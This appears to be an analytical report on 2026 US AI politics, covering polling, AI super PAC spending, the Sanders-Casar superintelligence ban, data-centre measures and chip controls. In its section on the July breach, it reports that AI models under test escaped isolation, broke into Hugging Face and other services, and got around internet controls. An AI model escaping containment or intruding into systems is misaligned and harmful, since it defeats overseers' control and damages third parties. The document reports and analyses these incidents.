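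The parties differ more about how things are going now. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Among all adults, 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, and some Republicans may hear questions about AI's pace or the government's response as a judgement on him. If so, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

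Polls conflict on whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60. But the AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or older. Fox News likewise found younger voters less likely to call regulation urgent. The results conflict possibly because many young people enjoy using AI but think it is changing too quickly, though differences between the samples could also explain part of the conflict.

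Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reports a similar result from an NBC poll in March. A party that wanted to make AI its own issue would have little competition, but it would first have to persuade many of its own supporters.

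### Do people vote on it?

Nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News that AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. But when Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to pick the two most important issues from a list, only 1% put AI first and 4% put it in their top two, compared with 46% for cost of living. Voters can call almost any issue urgent when asked about it alone, because they don't have to choose it over others.

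Data centres were hardly an issue before 2026. Reason calls them "a practical non-issue as early as last year" and doubts that anyone would have named them as a top concern in 2024. In NBC's October 2026 poll, 3% of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country.

A month later, in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report. The two NBC polls conflict less than they seem to, because a voter can name several crucial factors but only one most important issue. Reason describes the exit-poll question as one about AI data centres, but The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about "AI and data centers". If the second description is right, some of the combined 56% may have been thinking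 of jobs or chatbots.

The exit poll is good evidence that opposition to data centres was widespread and that many voters were willing to give it as a reason for their vote. It can't show how many votes this opposition changed. People often explain their choice by citing whatever their party has campaigned on, and a Democrat who disliked data centres would usually have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway.

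CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This is a reason for caution about larger claims. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) estimates that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat in 2026, up only slightly from 5% in 2024. Both figures are rough, since voters disappointed in a president sometimes misremember whether they supported him. If data centres moved many votes, they probably did so among independents or by keeping discouraged Republicans at home.

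The evidence from campaign advertising is also mixed. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to attack. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to try the issue. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), a Hart Research exit poll published by Climate Power, an advocacy group, found that battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. The poll does not show how many votes the issue changed.

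An issue that only 3% of voters put first could still decide a close election, if enough of them switched to the trailing candidate because of it. A candidate trailing by two percentage points needs just over 1% of voters to switch, because each switch also takes a vote from the opponent. Politicians may also respond to the fear of losing such voters before anyone can measure how many there are.

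Voters can hold officials accountable for data centres more easily than for the regulation of frontier models. They can see a data centre being built, oppose it at a local meeting and blame a particular official for the permit. Few people know whether their state requires AI developers to publish a safety framework, so legislators who weaken that requirement are less likely to lose votes.

### What do voters think of paying for safety?

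Pollsters have barely compared public support for restricting AI developers with support for funding safety work. None of the reported questions from the September polls covered money for safety research or institutes, or a choice between spending and rules.

The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising the federal AI testing office. Many of the restrictions in the survey had about the same support, and mandatory safety tests before release had more, at 72% in each party. Authorising an office is different from giving it a generous budget, and some supporters may have wanted the office because it could help the government to restrict developers.

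Eight in ten adults want the government to keep AI under human control, but it is also unclear from this result whether they want research into more controllable systems, a law against uncontrollable ones, or both. A useful poll would specify a sum for safety research and its cost to taxpayers, then let people choose between funding it, requiring testing, doing both, or doing neither.

Without such a poll, we don't know whether voters prefer safety spending to restrictions. Polls already show majority support for required testing, so if safety spending is politically easier than restrictions, it is probably because it faces weaker opposition.

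### Firm majorities and soft ones

The firmest finding is that Americans support mandatory safety standards and testing for AI. Most Republicans share this view, and support holds up when pollsters offer a ban, voluntary review or company-led standards as alternatives. Several pollsters using different methods have also found that most people think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation. Opposition to barring state AI laws also looks strong, but the evidence comes mainly from one institute with a stake in the result, and many opponents might accept federal rules in place of state laws.

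Majorities support a pause or a ban when the alternative is doing nothing, but not when the alternative is enforceable standards. Opposition to local data centres is high in several polls, but a ban on them lost its majority when the institute offered respondents safeguards as an alternative. A politician who proposed a pause could honestly claim majority support, but only until an opponent proposed mandatory testing.

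## What did AI money buy in the 2026 US elections?

Most Americans wanted stricter rules on AI in 2026, but few ranked the issue among their top concerns, so a politician might have more to fear from a well-funded group's advertising than from voters. Two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates, fought over AI policy in that year's congressional elections.

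### The crypto model

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how to use political spending against candidates it opposed. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that in 2024 the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) recalls that Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that year that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

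Fairshake also helped friendly candidates in both parties, but its threats probably mattered more, because one expensive defeat can frighten hundreds of legislators the group never has to attack. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) credits the campaign with a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money.

### Two networks

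Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to do the same for AI. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave it a combined $50 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Andreessen and Horowitz had put $70 million into crypto super PACs in the previous election cycle.

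The Leading the Future network has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A linked non-profit, Build American AI, runs ads for a national AI standard and does not have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future wants federal rules that override state laws and opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

Its rival, Public First, wants more transparency from AI companies and export controls on chips, and it opposes preemption unless Congress passes a strong federal standard. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. It too has an arm for each party, and a non-profit called Public First Action supports both.

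Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that nobody may use either gift to influence the election of a candidate. This condition matters less than it seems to, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donations on elections. It passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The non-profit says it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but it does not name its donors, so outsiders can't tell who paid for most of its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million directly to one of the super PACs.

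Both sides had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, Brockman's company, and rules that delayed new models could reduce OpenAI's value. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from rules that force its rivals to take precautions it already takes. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for it. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, was among those who advised on setting up the network.

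### The Bores race

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly win the general election. Leading the Future made Bores its main target. The group supported the RAISE Act as Governor Hochul signed it, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

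By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had supported him with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By primary day, 23 June, Leading the Future had spent just over $8 million.

Bores's allies spent roughly twice as much as his attackers, though totals for his side depend on which groups a source counts. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules, including $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen started. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026),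 an NPR report, gives a total of more than $29 million for all AI and tech groups on both sides. NPR discloses that Anthropic helps to fund it.

Bores still lost, coming second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million, so Lasher might well have won even if no AI group had spent anything.

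Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres and pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. On election night he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The attacks may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, now a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was on Bores's side of the argument, and the ads supporting Bores could explain his rise just as well as a backlash against the attacks. But Public First would probably have spent much less on him without the attacks.

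### Donors back out

Many OpenAI employees also objected to what Brockman, the company's president, was funding in the race. In September he dropped plans to give another $25 million. He told staff that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Conway had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

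Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million. Its reported spending and the money it had left after the election total about $75 million, so much of the promised money either never arrived or paid for things outside the published totals. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so it chose to stay out of many close races it could have afforded.

### The November results

NDTV Profit reported after the election that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates had been elected to Congress, with two races still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates won. White (2026) found only $79 million of spending by all AI super PACs in federal filings up to election day, in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. The networks' own totals probably include state races and other costs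 that her count leaves out.

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose to back. A group could win almost every race without influencing any of them by giving a dollar to every member of Congress in a safe seat. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks this down into wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races.

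Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) similarly reports that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates after the primaries.

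Money spent in safe seats can still affect who goes to Congress. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, and few people vote in primaries, so advertising can make more difference there. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it thought primaries were the better place to spend, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and the group put $27.4 million into them. The table lists some of the races in which AI money had a real chance to matter or had a clear result.

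| Race | AI money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham from American Mission and a super PAC linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost | Stan |
| Montana 1st district, House | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint from American Mission; over $1m against him from Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter AI rules | Flint lost | Stan; UA.News |
| North Carolina 1st district, House | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost in November | White |
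| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Over $1.6m for Valerie Foushee from Public First | Foushee won | Miller and colleagues |
| Colorado 8th district, House | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Manny Rutinel unseated Evans | White |
| Florida, governor | Over $2m for Byron Donalds from Leading the Future | Donalds won | NDTV Profit |

Graham's defeat was the most surprising. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and had picked her for the race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But the network and its ally did most of their spending on the race when the seat already looked in danger, so her loss shows that the money failed to save her but doesn't show that it caused her defeat.

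The national swing to the Democrats explains many of the results on both sides. Several of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans too. The clearest sign of the swing's effect is in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024 and he lost, then spent $64 million to stop his return in 2026 and he won. Brown faced a different opponent the second time, but Fairshake had probably claimed too much credit for his 2024 defeat, which was the basis for much of its reputation.

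Public First backed two new House members who know AI policy well. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law. UA.News reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Nobody knows whether either man needed the help. Rutinel won a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats, and he also received almost $1 million in support from Larsen's super PAC in his primary. Even so, two members experienced in writing AI legislation may matter more in Congress than a larger number with no particular interest in AI.

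### Fear of the money or fear of the voters?

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". If so, Leading the Future could benefit from Bores's defeat no matter who won instead, because it might discourage other legislators from regulating AI.

Little of what politicians did next fits this account. A month after the primary, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was stricter than the law Bores had sponsored. In Utah, Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his own campaign and won his primary on the same day that Bores lost. Even some of the people Leading the Future helped called for rules on AI. Donalds came out in favour of state regulation, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

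Deterrence is hard to detect, though, because legislators seldom announce that they have decided not to write a bill, and they may soften the bills they do write to avoid an attack. The first version of the FRONTIER Act overrode state safety rules, which is what Leading the Future most wanted from Congress. Lori Trahan changed that only after the election, and her party's new majorities explain the change at least as well as the network's losses do.

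The opposite claim is that the spending backfired and made AI an issue that people vote on. The day before the New York primary, Piper argued that Fairshake's method had worked because most voters pay no attention to crypto. But Americans were starting to care intensely about AI, so she thought Leading the Future had made "a bet against AI's own importance".

Her argument fits Manhattan better than the rest of the country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres ranked 10th out of 11 issues. Many voters did cite data centres in November's exit polls, but people would have fought data centres even without prompting from a super PAC.

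Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. He may be right about the 2026 winners, many of whom campaigned against technology companies. If so, electricity bills and worries about jobs probably did more to create that fear of voters than $8 million of advertisements in Manhattan.

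### Why the money may still block bills

Leading the Future can stop the next Congress from passing strict AI rules even if it fails to determine who gets elected. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", four more than Democrats will have.

Spending on safe seats suits that purpose because members who are sure of re-election stay long enough to gain power over committees. A group that helped them can expect them to listen when a bill comes up. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support from Think Big, said after the election that federal legislation should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". He may have held that view before he received the support, since the network looks for candidates who agree with it.

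Truthout also cites a Lever report that the House Democrats' five-member commission on AI is full of people who received unusually large support from AI super PACs, executives and investors. One is Foushee, whom Public First helped, so these donors do not all want the same thing from the commission.

The largest sums went to Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him. The watchdog group Public Citizen counted more than $220 million in such donations from AI executives who met him in September, almost three times what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress by White's count. Trump opposed strict AI rules before much of this money could have influenced him, but the donors have strong reason to keep his support because he can veto any bill that reaches him.

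Blocking bills would still not give Leading the Future the preemption it wants, which needs 60 votes too.

Companies also lobby Congress directly. WYSU reports that OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the reform group Issue One's review of disclosure records. Much of that must have gone to issues other than AI, since Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, competition and advertising. The specialist AI companies spend far less, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much.

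Lobbying has an advantage over election spending when the public is hostile, because it is less visible. Voters learn from an attack advertisement that an AI company's president or investors want a candidate to lose, but hardly any of them will hear about it when a lobbyist asks a committee's staff for a higher threshold or a later deadline.

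## How have pauses, bans and other hard limits on AI fared?

Hard limits have fared worse in Congress than any other kind of restriction, as one would expect if organised companies decide what passes, because a pause or a ban hurts developers most. But local voters and federal officials have imposed hard limits on the data centres and chips that AI depends on, mostly for reasons other than the danger of AI itself.

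### From a letter to a bill

The 2023 pause letter called on AI labs to pause for six months and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for the pause, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. No leading lab stopped, and no government stepped in. Musk founded a competing lab, xAI, the same year.

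A lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to pause and still keep training models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a month later that he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Such promises require no action until the condition is met. They support the case for a law or a treaty, but they also give companies a convenient reason not to act alone.

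In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, organised a shorter, narrower statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon signed it. The statement threatened no existing product, which probably helped it attract people who would never have endorsed a general pause. It left open how a government would recognise superintelligence before a company had built it.

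In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would stop

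The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, defined it as AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required AI to exceed people across most domains. A system that only equalled people at a wide range of office work might fit the first definition but not the second.

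The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", since a regulator who waited for a system to meet either definition might act too late. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban "AI building AI", and that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports. These two promises are hard to reconcile if the list is read broadly, because chatbots already on sale can write a convincing lie on request and developers already use their models to write the code for new ones. A narrow reading would spare these chatbots, but somebody would then have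 to devise a test that separates ordinary systems from dangerous ones.

The pause would cover far more than superintelligence. The House bill sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state frontier laws and about what the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. Until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Companies could presumably keep selling models they had already released. But the rule against modifying them could stop a developer from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw, at least until the department could supervise the work.

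The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Opponents of regulation normally benefit when Congress underfunds an agency or the Senate is slow to confirm its head. Under this bill, however, such delays would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have to lobby for a well-funded regulator, and anyone who wanted a permanent halt would have a reason to obstruct the regulator. The companies would much rather stop the bill from passing.

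Once the pause ended, a strict licensing system would require developers to submit their plans before starting work and get federal approval before release. Scripps News reports that building advanced AI would also require a federal charter, and that regulators would have unrestricted access to a developer's systems, premises and employees. A company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would let development continue unless officials found an imminent catastrophic risk.

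### Who supported it

Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain supported it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Neither spoke for his employer, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

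Some safety campaigners withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). His objection is stronger against the pause, which would hold back useful systems, than against the ban, because giving up a system able to disempower humanity is a loss only if nobody can get the benefits more safely.

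Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not pause alone. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what such an agreement might require. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the scale of AI training and prohibited some research. Because neither would trust the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Such an agreement would be far more demanding than a promise to slow down, and it would take years of diplomacy between two governments that both want to lead in AI.

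The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to the Oversight Committee. Neither had become law by December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants Democrats to use their first day in the majority to take up the pause and the ban. Democratic leaders have milder plans. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* lists data-centre rules, safety standards, monitoring and research as possible first steps for Senate Democrats. Sanders will probably chair the committee on health, education and labour, so he would not control the Commerce Committee, which received his bill. A pause would also need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and then the signature of a president who has promised not to slow AI down.

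### Data centres

Hard limits have passed most easily at the local level. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. The Cato Institute counts 21 successful measures in Ohio alone. If the two counts cover the same kinds of measure, Ohio accounted for nearly two-thirds of the national total. Some of the measures were outright bans or moratoriums, but others only changed zoning rules or required extra approval.

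A ballot measure avoids most of the veto points that stopped SB 1047. It goes directly to voters, so a company cannot block it by persuading one committee chair or a governor. Olson's free-rider problem is also weaker in local disputes. Each American had about $30 at stake in the hypothetical safety rule worth $10 billion. A household beside a proposed data centre may expect its home to lose thousands of dollars in value, and its neighbours are few enough to organise at a town meeting. Blocking the data centre directly costs the company that wants to build it and the landowner who hoped to sell. The town also gives up tax revenue, but it can decide for itself whether it values quiet more.

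According to Landes, the voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Texas also paused grid approvals, which can delay new data centres without a vote on the buildings themselves. Such a pause applies equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that store photographs.

Before he proposed the superintelligence ban, Sanders tried to connect data centres to the dangers of AI. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from those dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) explains that this law would have to cover jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards as well as safety. A month later the bill had no cosponsors in the Senate, although voters had been willing to block individual data centres because of their local effects.

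### Chips, and a block on two lines of models

The Commerce Department introduced the main controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It used powers it already had, so Congress did not have to pass a bill.

The controls hurt chipmakers and their Chinese customers most. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those chips would bring in about $22 billion. American AI developers lose much less and may gain, since the controls leave more chips for them and hold back their Chinese competitors. A hard limit on AI can therefore have the support of some of the largest AI companies.

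The export controls were meant to preserve America's lead over China and keep the Chinese military from using the chips. Any reduction in AI risk is incidental. A larger lead could give American companies time to be careful, but the controls don't require that, and the companies could instead use the lead to build more powerful systems sooner.

Officials can impose export controls without Congress, so they can also relax them without it, as the Trump administration did when it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make such changes harder. The Senate version, S. 4456 (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026), has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, including Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren. It would exempt "trusted United States persons" from licensing if they met ownership and security conditions (BillTrack50, 2026). That exemption should reduce opposition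 from American companies that run data centres abroad. A revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them.

Supporters want to attach the chip restrictions to the 2027 defence bill, because few members would vote down the whole bill over one item. Party leaders can keep an item out, as they did with preemption in 2025. This time the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both said they favoured adding chip restrictions. Negotiators were still working on the final text at the start of December.

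In 2026 the Commerce Department also blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Of the hard limits governments imposed, this came closest to the dangerous activity, because it applied to frontier models rather than the buildings or chips behind them. It needed no new vote in Congress and directly affected only one company and its customers. The department's powers over technology usually rest on national security, which overlaps with safety when the concern is cyberattacks or biological weapons. But blocking one company's models sets no standard for a competitor's next model. It also fits badly with Executive Order 14409, which, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

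### The July breach as a focusing event

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. The clearest example in AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the models also got into four other services, and that Anthropic and Meta then admitted to intrusions by their own models.

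The breach gave supporters of regulation a real case with a named victim. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement, which California left out of SB 53. In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills because of such incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders's office cited the same incidents as a reason for the proposed superintelligence ban.

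Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published the first draft of the FRONTIER Act in June, before the models escaped, so the breach did not cause all of this activity. An incident like this mostly helps people who already have a bill ready, because they can present it as the answer while others are still working out what happened.

More warnings followed from inside the industry. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, other researchers publicly backed him. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, although he thought the risk from present models was low. Employees of AI companies also circulated a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators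 working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

Later that month the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules. Their statements made it harder to defend Andreessen's claim, three years earlier, that people who wanted to slow AI were a cult.

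### What the companies paused

Some developers paused part of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it would pause part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said the same month that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 3 September Sanders's office complained that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its promises to pause. That was too harsh, since both companies had given up some training time. But OpenAI had already resumed training, and it released its newest model, Astra, the day of the complaint.

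OpenAI's next pause went further. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had stopped other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around its internet controls. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It would therefore judge for itself whether they were good enough, while its competitors kept training and its investors waited. The Sanders-Casar bill also ties the end of its pause to safety rules, but a government department would write them.

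A company's management can order a pause in an afternoon, which is why these pauses came within weeks of an incident. Management can end a pause just as quickly, and the pressure to do so grows if a competitor catches up in the meantime, even though the danger has not changed.

### Why no statute followed

Congress passed no law on frontier AI between the July breach and early December. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one measure before the midterms, a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, admitted in November that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything."

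The breach raised the issue's priority but removed none of the veto points. Trump still opposed binding rules, the Senate still needed 60 votes, and an election was less than four months away. Supporters of action also wanted different measures, including a shutdown duty, audits and a ban. Unlike a disaster that injures thousands of people, the breach gave voters no reason to punish legislators for delay, because it most obviously harmed a technology company whose platform most of them had never used.

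A separate scandal in November was followed by faster action on chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist a week later. Officials may already have been preparing these steps, but the department had the legal power to act at once, and Congress had a defence bill it could amend. No federal agency had comparable powers over AI training, so the July breach led only to new proposals.

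The breach may still lead to a law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans but will find it hard to pass one. Ted Cruz, who championed preemption in 2025, said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk". Republicans like him could supply the missing votes for audits or incident reports, but there is no sign they would vote for a pause.

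### Do popular limits reach the dangerous activity?

That leaves data-centre moratoria as the hard limits voters can most easily secure. Even some campaigners who fear superintelligence think data centres are the wrong target. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a company could build abroad or find algorithms that get more out of its existing computers. Chinese firms such as Alibaba would continue regardless, so the group calls a domestic ban "unilateral disarmament".

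Cato, which opposes a national ban but would let communities decide for themselves, also warns that construction will move. It cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia and Musk's idea of putting them in space. This evidence is weak, because Google may have planned to build in Malaysia anyway and data centres in orbit are not yet an alternative to those on the ground. The November chip rule is better evidence. The Commerce Department needed it because Chinese developers could use restricted chips in other countries without bringing them home. An American company could rent computing power elsewhere in the same way.

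Moving is not easy, however. Landes notes that the White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies on power supply, infrastructure costs and community investment. The companies would have had little reason to make them if they could easily build elsewhere. Good sites need a lot of electricity, and starting again at a new one takes time. The federal government could also use export controls to limit how many advanced chips go to data centres abroad, although a president who wants rapid growth would be unlikely to do so to support a moratorium.

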